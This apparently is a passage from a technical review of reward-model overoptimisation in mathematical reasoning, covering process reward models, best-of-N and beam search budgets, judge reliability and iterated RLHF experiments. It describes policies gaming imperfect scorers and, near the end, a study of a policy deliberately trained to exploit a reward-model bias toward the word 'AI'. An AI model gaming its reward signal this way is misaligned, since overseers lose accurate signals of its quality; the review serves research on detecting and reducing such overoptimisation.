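*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimates that about 8 per cent of solutions with right answers on MATH, a set of competition problems, had incomplete or incorrect reasoning. The rate reached 30 per cent at one difficulty level. It was also about 30 per cent on problems where the majority vote failed and only one of 256 samples reached the right answer. Right answers that take many samples to find seem more likely to be lucky, which is a reason to expect the share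 of solutions with invalid reasoning to grow with the sampling budget.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts read solutions from twelve open models and look for the first wrong step. Among the solutions with right final answers, the share that contained a mistake rose steeply with difficulty:

| Problem set | Level | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 3.5% |
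| MATH | Competition | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% |

These percentages depend on how strict the readers were. Zheng and colleagues counted a missing justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity, whereas Wang and colleagues let their readers ignore minor slips that did not change the answer. A researcher comparing two rounds of adversarial retraining therefore has to give the readers the same instructions both times.

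Stronger models make fewer of these mistakes but still make some. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, tested four leading models on 32 problems. Of the solutions that reached the right answer, 4 of 29 were flawed for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These rates are probably much higher than on ordinary problems, because the researchers chose problems on which a small model had reached the right answer only through bad reasoning.

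The same paper shows that the two judges can disagree widely at very large sampling budgets. A small model trained only on final-answer rewards reached the correct answer at least once in 1,024 samples on about 58 per cent of the 2024 problems from AIME, an American competition. It produced a correct solution whose reasoning also passed a check by Gemini 2.5 Pro on only 26.7 per cent.

Memorised answers may be part of the cause. Mang and colleagues asked the small model for final answers without any reasoning, and the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 33 to 73 per cent of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83 per cent on problems where the model had written a "miracle step", a sudden jump to the right result like the last line of Solution E. The researchers note that this is only a correlation. If memorisation is the cause, though, final-answer matching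 will be least reliable on old benchmarks with widely published answers.

### Human step labels and ProcessBench

Human step labels address the problem directly, but few ready-made ones exist for testing. PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released, is mostly training data. Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 complete solutions in its test set suitable for error-finding, because the solutions from the second phase of labelling all stop at the first mistake.

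ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions. Three annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics read each one, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined them until three gave the same answer. If no three of the five agreed, Zheng and colleagues discarded the solution. In all, they discarded about 30 per cent of solutions. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators had agreed on the location of the error only 47.8 per cent of the time, even though they could consult a reference solution.

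Discarding those solutions could remove the failures the test is meant to find, because the strange solutions that win at large budgets are also likely to be hard to judge. It would be safer to keep the hard-to-judge solutions as undecided and compute the overoptimisation curve twice, once counting them as right and once as wrong.

ProcessBench measures two accuracies for a scorer: the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the first wrong step, and the share of correct solutions in which it finds no error. The benchmark combines them into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, so that a scorer cannot do well by approving or rejecting everything. For example, a PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K found the first error in 29.8 per cent of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and passed 86.1 per cent of the correct ones, for an F1 of 44.3. The separate accuracies are useful after a hardening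 round, because a rise in the first and a drop in the second show that the PRM has become stricter as well as better at finding errors.

Researchers still use ProcessBench. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports F1 scores on it and finds that a PRM trained on automatically generated step labels did very badly. But ProcessBench cannot supply an overoptimisation curve, because its solutions are fixed and come from ordinary sampling, not from the top of a scorer's ranking. Liu and colleagues warn more generally that a reward model's accuracy at telling good solutions from bad may not match its performance in best-of-N or search. A retrained PRM could therefore gain several points of F1 while the peak of its overoptimisation curve stayed where it was.

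For the curve itself, people have to read the selected solutions that reach the right final answer. Those with a wrong final answer must contain a mistake, so they don't need a reader. In the invented example with 500 test problems and one selected solution per problem at each budget, people would read 350 solutions at N = 4, 380 at 32 and 400 at 256. With three readers per solution, one scorer requires about 3,400 readings. A retrained scorer requires fewer new readings, because the two scorers will often select the same solution.

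### Why rollouts measure the chance of success

Some developers replace human step labels with rollouts, which are repeated completions of a partial solution. Yu and colleagues used rollouts to check whether beam search had discarded every workable candidate. They counted a partial solution as valid if any of 4 completions on GSM8K, or any of 16 on MATH, reached the right answer. This criterion fits because they wanted to know whether the search could still have succeeded from that point.

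A rollout label does not establish whether the steps so far are correct. If the policy reaches the right answer from a given step with probability p, the chance that at least one of m completions succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^m, which is 56 per cent when p = 0.05 and m = 16. Two very different steps could both have this p. One is Solution E's faulty line, 5x = 6x − 7, from which the policy occasionally recovers by starting again or making a second mistake. The other is a sound but unusual first step on a very hard problem, which the policy can rarely finish. Rollouts will label each step valid 56 per cent of the time. More completions would make the estimate of p more precise but would not distinguish the two steps.

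The value of p also depends on the policy that writes the completions. A stronger policy recovers from more mistakes, so it will label more wrong steps as valid. If the policy improves from round to round and also does the rollouts, the gold reference changes between the curves. Using one fixed policy for all rollouts prevents this, but the labels will still be poor for types of solution that the policy seldom writes.

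Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, call a scorer that predicts success a value model rather than a PRM. They trained otherwise similar scorers on labels from rollouts, a prompted language model or people, and tested each in two ways.

| Source of training labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
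|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Prompted language model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the scorers in opposite orders. Best-of-8 accuracy varies by only 1 point, so that ranking could partly be luck, but the 16-point gap on ProcessBench is much harder to dismiss. The human labels also cover different solutions from the other two sets. A developer who used only best-of-8 would have chosen the scorer that is worst at finding wrong steps.

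Zhang and colleagues explain that an effective PRM gives low scores to solutions like E. If those solutions match the answer key, rejecting them can lower measured accuracy. A hardening round that teaches a PRM to catch bad reasoning could therefore lower its curve under final-answer matching, even though the PRM has improved.

### Larger models as judges

Gao and colleagues, and the later study of iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), used a reward model as the gold reference. It could not be wrong in those experiments, because the researchers had defined the truth by its scores. Mathematical correctness does not depend on any model's scores, so a larger reward model is useful as a gold reference for mathematics only if it is accurate.

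A larger model is not necessarily a more reliable gold reference. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome reward model with 72 billion parameters. It was among the best at picking one of eight solutions, with an accuracy of 68.9 per cent, against 66.2 for majority voting. On ProcessBench, however, its F1 was 38.9, compared with 56.5 for the 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on human labels, and it wrongly reported an error in roughly half of the fully correct solutions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the larger model, which was trained to score whole solutions but here had to score unfinished ones. Still, if it served as the gold reference for a PRM, many of the errors attributed to the PRM would be errors in the reference.

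A language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict can do considerably better. In late 2024, o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, reached an F1 of 87.9 on ProcessBench, while GPT-4o reached 61.9. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on flawed solutions with those of human experts and obtained an F1 of 0.90, though on a different task from ProcessBench. Such a judge is cheap enough to run on every selected solution.

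However, even a good model judge can be overoptimised. In the AIME test with 1,024 samples, a problem counts as solved if Gemini approves any one of its solutions, so a single wrong approval is enough to count an unsolved problem as solved. With best-of-N, the judge grades only the selected solution for each problem, so it has fewer chances to be wrong. But a scorer that makes the same mistakes as the judge will tend to select the solutions the judge misgrades.

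### Experts and formal checkers for proofs

Many problems in advanced mathematics ask for a proof, so there is no final answer to compare with a reference. Expert graders can instead judge whether the argument is valid and complete, as they did during the development of DeepSeekMath-V2, a model trained to write and check proofs. Human judgement takes substantial labour. For example, *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of human step labels for leading models' solutions to open-ended problems, took more than 500 hours to annotate.

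Experts can follow arguments that no training set contains, so expert grading suits the unusual solutions that rank highest in a large pool. But a scorer selected those solutions for being convincing, and the mistakes it missed may also be hard for people to see. The agreement rates on ProcessBench suggest that doctoral-level readers often disagree even on ordinary samples.

Formal checking avoids this difficulty. In a language such as Lean, a program verifies that every line of a proof follows from the rules, however unusual the approach. Wang and colleagues point out that formal proofs cannot contain the hidden mistakes that an answer key misses, but in early 2025 they still found it a significant challenge to translate ordinary mathematics into a formal language.

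Translation errors can make an invalid solution pass or a valid one fail. If the formal statement differs from the original problem, a correct formal proof may establish the wrong thing. If the translator silently repairs a gap, the checker will approve the formal proof even though the written solution was invalid. A failed translation does not show whether the original solution is valid. Unless the translator handles all of the selected solutions, including the strange ones, the curve will describe only those that were easy to formalise.

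### Separate judges for training and testing

If the same judge labels the retraining data in a hardening round and is used to draw the new curve, its consistent mistakes affect both the scorer and the test. The scorer learns to give high scores to the flawed solutions that the judge accepts, the search finds more of them, and the test counts them as successes.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in 200 of the policy's solutions contains a type of flaw that the judge always misses. Before retraining, the scorer gives such solutions middling scores and rarely selects them. Retraining on the judge's labels then makes the scorer rank them above everything else. The chance that a pool contains at least one of them is only 2 per cent with 4 samples, but 72 per cent with 256. At N = 256, the system now returns a flawed solution to most problems, and the judge marks all of these solutions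 as right.

In the extreme case, the scorer becomes a perfect copy of the judge. Best-of-N then returns a solution that the judge accepts whenever the pool contains one, so accuracy as measured by the judge can never fall as N grows. The peak would disappear from the curve even if true accuracy were collapsing.

New test problems do not solve this, because a judge that misses a type of flaw on the training problems will miss it on new ones too. The answer key has the same limitation. If final answers decide both which solutions the scorer learns to approve and which selections count as right, Solution E counts as a success in both training and testing.

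Training and evaluation can easily share a judge without anyone noticing. *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used one fine-tuned model to check answers both when collecting training data and when measuring accuracy, so any answer format the model misread would affect both stages. APRM trains a PRM against a generator of errors and uses a rule-based oracle, which raises a similar question about which errors the rules can recognise.

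Mang and colleagues faced a stronger form of this problem, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics for their reward model, scored its training examples and judged the policy trained with it. They checked Gemini against human experts and found no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained policy's output. A developer who retrains a scorer could run a smaller check by asking people who did not label the training data to read a random sample of the solutions selected at the smallest and largest budgets. If, at the largest budget, these readers reject a larger share of the solutions that the original judge accepted, the original curve is too high at large budgets, where any remaining peak is likely to be.

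## The curve before any hardening: search guided by a fixed scorer

We can credit a hardening round with moving a peak only if we know where the peak was before. Several studies have measured accuracy at different search budgets with a fixed scorer. They report that accuracy starts to fall anywhere from three beams to several hundred samples, depending on the scorer, the problems and the search rule. All check only final answers, so they count solutions that reach the right answer by luck, such as Solution E, as correct.

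### A peak near 400 samples

In an early result, Cobbe and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter outcome verifier to rank solutions to GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to 400, then started to fall. They had trained the verifier on only 100 solutions per problem, and larger pools are more likely to contain rare types of mistake.

The figure of 400 is a rough guide, because the test set had about 1,000 problems. If the solutions selected at two budgets differ in correctness on a tenth of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1 percentage point, which is enough to move the peak of a flat curve to a much larger or smaller budget. The peak also mattered little in practice, because Cobbe and colleagues used 100 solutions for most of their tests and found that this captured most of the benefit with modest compute.

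They also let the highest-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. Using only the top 3 to 5 worked best with 100 solutions, while using roughly the top 30 worked best with 3,200. A larger pool contains more good solutions, so more of them can vote, but the result also fits the idea that the single highest-ranked solution becomes less trustworthy as the pool grows.

In another test, a large policy with a small verifier did much better than a small policy with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking the solution thoroughly. Such a verifier can rank ordinary solutions well and still misrank the unusual ones that score highest in a very large pool.

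### Guided search against repeated sampling

Yu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between PRM-guided search and repeated sampling. Their policies were based on two open models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and they tested each on GSM8K and MATH. They trained the PRMs on Math-Shepherd, a dataset whose step labels come from rollouts, and repeated each experiment three times.

With one sample per problem, guided search solved more problems than repeated sampling. It can do this because it uses the scorer to select among several candidate steps while building each solution. With 32 samples, guided search trailed repeated sampling by about 5 points on GSM8K and by nearly 30 on MATH.

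These numbers measure coverage, and guided search was still improving at 32 samples, so they are not evidence that the accuracy of a selected answer had peaked and started to fall. The crossing shows that the scorer was throwing away solutions the policy could have found.

Selected accuracy can be well below coverage. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested a 7-billion-parameter policy and a PRM from the Qwen2.5-Math family on 23 sets of problems. On average, at least one of 8 samples was right for 79.8 per cent of problems, but best-of-8 returned a right answer for only 72.7 per cent. Beam search reached 71.9 per cent, not significantly different from best-of-8, while generating considerably more text. So a large lead in coverage for repeated sampling may become small or disappear once the scorer has to choose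 an answer.

Yu and colleagues also examined why search failed when guided by outcome value models, which are scorers trained on final answers to predict whether a partial solution will end up right. In 77 to 89 per cent of the failures, the policy had written at least one workable partial solution, but the scorer had pruned all the workable ones. In the rest, the policy had not produced any.

That share depends on a generous definition of "workable". On MATH, a partial solution counted if at least one of 16 completions succeeded, so some of the discarded ones were unlikely to reach the right answer. Dropping them for better-looking candidates was reasonable, even though the search then failed. Still, if most failures come from pruning, a better scorer could prevent many of them.

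### Easy and hard problems

Yu and colleagues reported that the scorer's failures got worse on harder problems. Snell and colleagues found what at first looks like the opposite when they compared beam search with best-of-N across difficulty levels, using the same PRM for both. On the easiest two levels, the accuracy of beam search fell as the budget grew, while that of best-of-N did not. On the next two levels, beam search consistently beat best-of-N.

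The two findings are compatible, because Snell and colleagues measured the accuracy of the selected answer and Yu and colleagues measured coverage. On an easy problem, most of the policy's solutions are already right, so search can improve accuracy only a little, and each time it finds a wrong solution that the PRM scores highly, it may replace a right answer with a wrong one. On a harder problem, the policy seldom succeeds without guidance, so even an imperfect PRM can raise accuracy. But few partial solutions to a hard problem are workable, so the scorer is more likely to prune all the workable ones, which can leave search with lower coverage than repeated sampling.

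A curve averaged over a whole test set therefore depends on the mix of problems. As an invented example, suppose beam search has the following accuracies on easy and hard problems.

| Problems | 4 beams | 16 beams | 64 beams | 256 beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88% | 90% | 87% | 82% |
| Hard | 20% | 26% | 30% | 32% |
| Test set with 80% easy problems | 74.4% | 77.2% | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| Test set with 50% easy problems | 54.0% | 58.0% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
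| Test set with 20% easy problems | 33.6% | 38.8% | 41.4% | 42.0% |

The same scorer and policy peak at 16 beams on the first test set, 64 on the second and 256 or more on the third. If a developer switched to a harder benchmark after a hardening round, that switch alone could move the peak by a factor of 16.

Keeping the test set fixed does not fully solve this if the policy improves, because some hard problems become easy. That alone could move the peak to a smaller budget and hide a real improvement in the scorer. Plotting a separate curve for each difficulty level, with the levels set once by the original policy, would show both effects.

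### Unfamiliar problems

A PRM may also be less reliable on problems unlike those in its training data. Cinquin and colleagues found that the PRM's scores correlated more strongly with whether the final answer was right on GSM8K and MATH, which the PRM had trained on, than on the other problem sets. The correlation was also higher near the end of a solution (about 0.5) than ten steps earlier (about 0.37).

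They read the weaker correlation at early steps as a sign that the PRM judges those steps badly. But some of the drop would occur even with a perfect PRM, because a policy can make a mistake after a sound opening, so no score for the opening could predict the final answer as well as a score for the finished solution. Either way, beam search makes its first cuts when the scores are least predictive of the outcome. In the same tests, a search that always kept only the best-scored next step did no better with 20 candidates to choose from than with 6.

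The clearest declines at small budgets come from Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and the same Qwen PRM scorer as Cinquin and colleagues. They increased the number of beams and candidate steps per beam together, from 1 to 8. On MATH, which is in-distribution for the PRM, beam search stayed competitive with other methods. It began to get worse at about 5 beams on OlympiadBench and at about 3 on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

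Each of these curves is based on only 100 problems, so the exact turning points are uncertain. The main results used more problems for most benchmarks and averaged five runs. They compare a single sample with a search using 5 beams and 5 candidate steps per beam.

| Benchmark | Single sample | Beam search, highest score wins | Beam search, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 70.6% | 77.4% | 78.4% |
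| OlympiadBench | 33.6% | 38.5% | 41.1% |
| ScienceQA | 56.0% | 44.8% | 62.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.1% | 31.1% | 46.7% |
| Knights & Knaves | 44.2% | 38.0% | 56.6% |

On ScienceQA, the answers selected by beam search were 11 points less accurate than a single sample, far more than chance would explain with 500 questions. Accuracy was also lower on CommonsenseQA and on Knights & Knaves, a set of logic puzzles, though the puzzle set had only 100 problems. On OlympiadBench, 5 beams were still better than one sample, so the search helped before it began to lower accuracy.

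Accuracy does not always peak early on unfamiliar subjects. Dalal and colleagues used a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data to guide beam search on questions from ten subjects, including medicine and logic. All three of their policies were more accurate with 4 beams than with a single sample, by 3.4 to 8.9 points. They tried no more than 4 beams, so the peak is censored at 4. When they replaced the PRM with perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is under the policy, one policy did no better with 4 beams than with a single sample, and the other two lost 3.9 and 5.4 points.

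This comparison held the policies and the search rule constant, so it is good evidence that the choice of scorer can move a peak. In the model of Dalal and colleagues, search is sure to help up to a pool of

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²),

where Δ is the difference in quality between right and wrong solutions and σ is the typical size of the scorer's random error. If Δ is 2.33 times σ, the pool can hold about 16 candidates. If σ then shrinks by 22 per cent, the ratio rises to 3 and the pool can hold 91. In their searches each beam got as many continuations as there were beams, so this would take the useful number of beams from 4 to 9. But perplexity and a trained PRM are very different scorers, and the same PRM before and after one hardening round would probably differ much less.

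It is unclear why the PRM in one study still helped on unfamiliar subjects at 4 beams while the PRM in the other was already doing harm at 3. The studies used different policies, questions and scorers. Math-Shepherd labels estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, whereas Fadeeva and colleagues ranked partial solutions by the probability that every step so far was correct. With a scorer trained to predict success instead, their beam search reached 64.8 per cent on ScienceQA, 20 points higher.

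One of their examples shows how a correctness scorer can mislead a search. The problem defined a sequence in which each term is twice the previous term plus 1, and asked a question about prime numbers. Beam search favored solutions that kept computing more terms, because the PRM scored these steps 1.000. By the eleventh step the search had reached the 21st term, and it never got to the argument about primes.

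Ordinary hardening might not fix this. In Lightman and colleagues' labelling scheme, people mark a solution's steps until they find the first mistake, and these steps contained none. The labeller would need a way to mark a step as true but useless.

### Moving the peak without retraining

Fadeeva and colleagues propose a search rule that gives a single high score less influence. To write one solution, it works as follows:

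1. The policy proposes one candidate for the next step.
2. The PRM estimates the probability V that the step is correct, and a separate model estimates the probability Q that the solution will reach the right answer from there.
3. The search accepts the step with probability (V × Q)^α, where α is a number that the developer chooses.
4. If it rejects the step, the policy proposes another, up to a limit of five. If it rejects all five, it picks one of them at random, giving better-scored steps a higher chance.
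5. The process repeats until the solution is complete.

The search writes several solutions independently in this way and returns the most common final answer.

For the fraction problem, suppose the usual opening, with a denominator of 3x − 7, has V × Q = 0.88, and the sound but unusual opening, with 2k and 5k, has 0.30. A beam search that keeps two partial solutions will drop the unusual opening whenever two versions of the usual one are available. The new rule with α = 1 accepts the unusual opening 30 per cent of the time when the policy proposes it. With α = 10, the rule is about 47,000 times more likely to accept a proposed usual opening than a proposed unusual one, so a high α restores much of beam search's strictness.

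Even then, the solutions do not compete with one another, which makes it harder for near-copies of one high-scoring solution to fill the final set. On 100 OlympiadBench problems, beam search's solutions had a diversity of 0.18, where 0 means identical texts. The new rule reached 0.43 with α = 10, and plain repeated sampling reached 0.55.

The new rule also uses an extra scorer, Q, which could account for part of its advantage. Fadeeva and colleagues separated the effect of the rule from that of Q. The table gives average accuracy over the five benchmarks.

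| Search rule | PRM alone | PRM and predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, highest score wins | 46.0% | 53.6% |
| Beam search, majority vote | 57.0% | 60.8% |
| Random acceptance with α = 10, majority vote | 61.8% | 63.1% |

With the PRM alone, changing the selection rule raised accuracy from 46.0 to 61.8 per cent. Most of that gain came from replacing the final choice with a majority vote, which is much simpler than the full method. On ScienceQA, the vote alone turned an 11-point loss against a single sample into a 6-point gain. The PRM was the same under both rules, but at that budget the search had passed its peak under the original one.

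Random acceptance held up better than beam search as the budget grew, but the tests stopped at 8 solutions, so performance could still peak at a larger budget. Random acceptance also cannot correct for a scorer that consistently scores the wrong reasoning higher. One ScienceQA question was whether "pink" would appear on a dictionary page that runs from "parrot" to "property". It would, because "pink" falls between them alphabetically, and a majority vote among ordinary samples got this right. But the PRM gave higher scores to solutions that compared the meanings of the words, so the guided search reached the wrong answer.

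Dalal and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a different correction that would estimate how much the search inflates the highest score in a pool and subtract that amount. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate's score would not change their order, so the correction could help only if the amount varied between candidates, for example when they come from pools of different sizes.

A better scorer may not be enough if the search rule stays the same. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a case where beam search gives a suboptimal result even when guided by a true value function, which gives the exact expected reward from each partial solution. Halfway through, the search has dropped every solution that began with one of the two possible openings. To avoid this, it would need a number of beams that grows exponentially with the length of the solution, and 512 beams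 would be too few for a text of 20 tokens.

The baseline for any hardening round should therefore include the search rule. If retraining the PRM on its mistakes raised the first figure in the table from 46 to 55 per cent, the PRM would have improved, but a developer could have reached 57 per cent by keeping the old PRM and taking a majority vote.

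## A complete set of round-by-round curves, from preference training

No published study seems to have measured a PRM's curve before adversarial retraining and again after every round. The closest is an experiment by Wolf and colleagues, who retrained a reward model over four rounds and plotted gold reward against optimisation pressure in each. The policy followed general instructions, the reward models gave one score to a whole answer, and the pressure came from reinforcement learning. The experiment did not involve mathematics, PRMs or search.

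### Four rounds with a simulated human

In RLHF, the reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and the policy then trains against it. Iterated RLHF collects new choices on the trained policy's answers and repeats the process. Wolf and colleagues replaced the people with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. Each round ran as follows:

1. The latest policy, a language model with 410 million parameters, writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark.
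2. The gold model picks the better answer in each pair.
3. A new reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, trains on these choices. It starts from the same initial weights in every round.
4. The policy trains against the reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
5. Every 300 steps, the policy answers 2,000 unseen instructions, and both reward models score the answers.

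For a single run, step 5 produces about 20 points per curve and 40,000 gold scores per round. The gold model is at least 40 times larger than the models that learn from it. Wolf and colleagues followed the single-round set-up of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). According to that paper, the size gap simulates how human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

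The horizontal axis of each curve is the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one. Most of the results combine eight random seeds, with measurements grouped by KL and averaged within each group. Some runs move further from the original policy than others, so the points at the far right may average over fewer runs than the points on the left.

Wolf and colleagues varied three things between rounds.

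| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | The latest round only; all rounds pooled; a sample of constant size from all rounds |
| Reward model | The latest only; the mean score of every round's model; the lowest of their scores; one model with averaged weights |
| Starting policy | The original policy; the previous round's trained policy; a blend |

The blend averages the weights of two policies, the one that started the previous round and the one that came out of it:

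start(k) = (1 − η) × start(k − 1) + η × trained(k − 1).

With η = 1, training simply continues from the previous round. With a smaller η, the policy keeps only part of what it learned.

### How the curves changed

In the first round, gold reward fell below zero beyond a KL of about 200, while the policy was still training for a higher score. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive over the same KL range with every method of handling the preference data, provided the policy restarted from the original policy each round.

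Pooling all the data worked best, with its clearest lead at KL values between 50 and 200. With pooled data, each round narrowed the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores, and raised the gold reward the policy could reach at a given KL. But the improvements shrank, and most methods had largely levelled off after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round whichever options Wolf and colleagues chose.

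These results are good evidence that retraining reduced the loss at high pressure. They are weaker evidence about the position of the peak, because the study does not estimate each round's peak KL or the uncertainty in it. The curves fit either a later peak or a peak in the same place with a gentler decline after it.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) describes a clearer delay. It used rubrics, or written grading criteria, as the reward in reinforcement learning on health and finance questions. With the initial rubrics, or rubrics refined using a single pair of answers, performance peaked early and then fell rapidly. With rubrics refined repeatedly using varied, very good answers, performance did not decline until late in training. However, a rubric may be easier to correct than the weights of a PRM because a developer can read and edit it directly.

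Combining reward models improved results less than pooling data. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or weights of the models from all rounds worked about as well as using the latest model alone. With the 160-million-parameter models, taking the mean or lowest score came close to the pooled-data result by the fourth round. These two methods require every round's model to score every answer during training, whereas pooling only lengthens reward model training.

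### What average scores miss

The reward model's mean score can be close to the gold model's even if the two disagree badly about a few answers. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full score distributions, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

They first rescale each model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a model which merely uses a different scale does not count as different. They then measure how similar the scores are within each model and between the two:

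MMD² = average k(p, p′) + average k(g, g′) − 2 × average k(p, g).

Here p and p′ are two different scores from the reward model, g and g′ are two from the gold model, and k measures the similarity of two scores, which is 1 when they are equal and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. If the two models' scores have the same distribution, the terms cancel and the result is 0, apart from sampling error.

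Suppose the gold model scores nine answers in ten slightly above average and the tenth very low, while the reward model scores those nine slightly below average and the tenth very high.

| Share of answers | Gold score | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 10% | −3 | 3 |

Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so those statistics can't distinguish them. With k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), the average similarity is 0.82 within each model and 0.65 between the two models, which gives an MMD² of about 0.33.

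In the experiment, MMD fell at first as the policy moved towards the kind of answers in the reward model's training data. It rose again once the policy moved past them, most steeply in the first round but also in later ones. So even the last reward model became unreliable under enough optimisation pressure, at KL values where the mean scores looked fairly close.

MMD cannot show whether the two models give high scores to the same answers, because it compares the overall distributions of scores and not the scores for each answer. If a reward model gave exactly the right number of high scores, but all to bad answers, its MMD would be 0. The results also suggest that a low MMD is not enough for a good policy. Training on only the latest data gave a consistently low MMD in the fourth round, but a lower gold reward than pooling.

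MMD would be a poor choice for a PRM. A gold reference that marks solutions right or wrong produces only two values, while a PRM produces a range, so the distributions would differ even if the PRM ranked every solution correctly. The check that Gui and colleagues use for best-of-N, the share of right solutions at each rank, tests the ranking more directly.

### Restarting the policy

Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by resetting the policy to its original weights before each round. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, and its mean gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers after so much training. When they reset the policy each time but kept the same rule for sampling preference data, performance improved in every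 round.

The blend improved steadily on average, but it could not recover the runs that had overoptimised most. It did better with the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues think it might match a full restart after more rounds.

The experiment does not test the logarithmic gain that Gao and colleagues predicted, although gains did shrink over the rounds, as their formula predicts. The formula assumes that one policy covers the total distance in k short stages. In the experiment, the policies that continued from one round to the next trained for a full 6,000 steps every round, long enough to overoptimise before switching to the next reward model. The policies that restarted each round did not accumulate distance across rounds.

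A full restart protects best against overoptimisation, but it also discards anything useful the policy had learned, which may limit final performance.

### Targeted data or simply more data

Pooling increased the training set from 1,000 comparisons in the first round to 4,000 in the fourth. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and that larger models did not pass this threshold with much less data. Their models and data were different, but if a similar threshold applied here, the first-round reward model had too little training data, which may explain much of the collapse in that round.

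When Wolf and colleagues used only the latest round's data, the fourth reward model had 1,000 comparisons, the same number as the first, but still avoided the first round's collapse. This suggests that it matters which answers the comparisons cover, not only how many there are. However, this setting had only four seeds, and the policy that wrote the answers had already benefited from three earlier rounds of labels.

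Pooling did even better, so the amount of data seems to matter too. The study has no equal-data control with 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers, which would separate the two effects.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) comes closer to that control, using human judges. It compares two policies trained with identical settings against different reward models. The first reward model learned from about 44,000 ordinary comparisons. The second learned from the same number, split evenly between ordinary answers, answers selected by best-of-N, and answers from policies that had already been through RLHF. People clearly preferred the second policy. Each run drew some of its prompts from its own comparison data, so the prompts also differed somewhat. The result is still fairly strong evidence that better-chosen data can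 improve a policy without increasing the amount of data.

A method that needs no new labels at all points the same way. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrained the reward model on the original comparisons but gave more weight to pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write. The weight of a pair is

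w = [new probability of answer 1 / old probability] × [new probability of answer 2 / old probability].

If the current policy is three times as likely as the original to write one answer and half as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. The reweighted reward models produced significantly better policies than standard RLHF on summarisation and on AlpacaFarm.

Ackermann and colleagues explain that a reward model cannot match human preferences everywhere, so it should be most accurate on the answers the policy now writes. But reweighting can only emphasise answers already collected. If the original sample contains nothing like Solution D, the wrong solution that gave 35 as the answer to the fraction problem, no choice of weights will teach a scorer to reject it, so hardening would still need new examples.

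The amount of data may also explain part of the plateau. Adding 1,000 comparisons each round doubles the pool in round two but enlarges it by only half in round three and a third in round four. If robustness grows roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, each addition should help less than the last, however well the developer chooses the comparisons. This cannot be the whole explanation, because improvement also slowed for most of the methods that did not pool the data.

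### When more rounds do not fix the flaw

A particular flaw can keep changing after average reward plateaus. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, ran five rounds of iterated RLHF on a policy they had deliberately trained to write better answers when it used the word "AI". The judge, GPT-4.1, did not favour the word itself. But only the preferred answer contained it in 41 per cent of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12 per cent, so the reward model learned to score answers containing the word more highly.

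Hahm and colleagues pooled the data and restarted the policy every round, as in the most reliable setting of Wolf and colleagues. The share of answers containing "AI" still rose rapidly in each of the first three rounds. The rise slowed in the fourth round, but retraining did not suppress it substantially until the fifth. Answer quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

The delay comes from the use of pairs. After the first round, nearly all of the policy's answers contained "AI", so in most new pairs both answers did. A preference between two such answers doesn't show whether the word is good or bad, so these pairs could only dilute the misleading ones from the first round.

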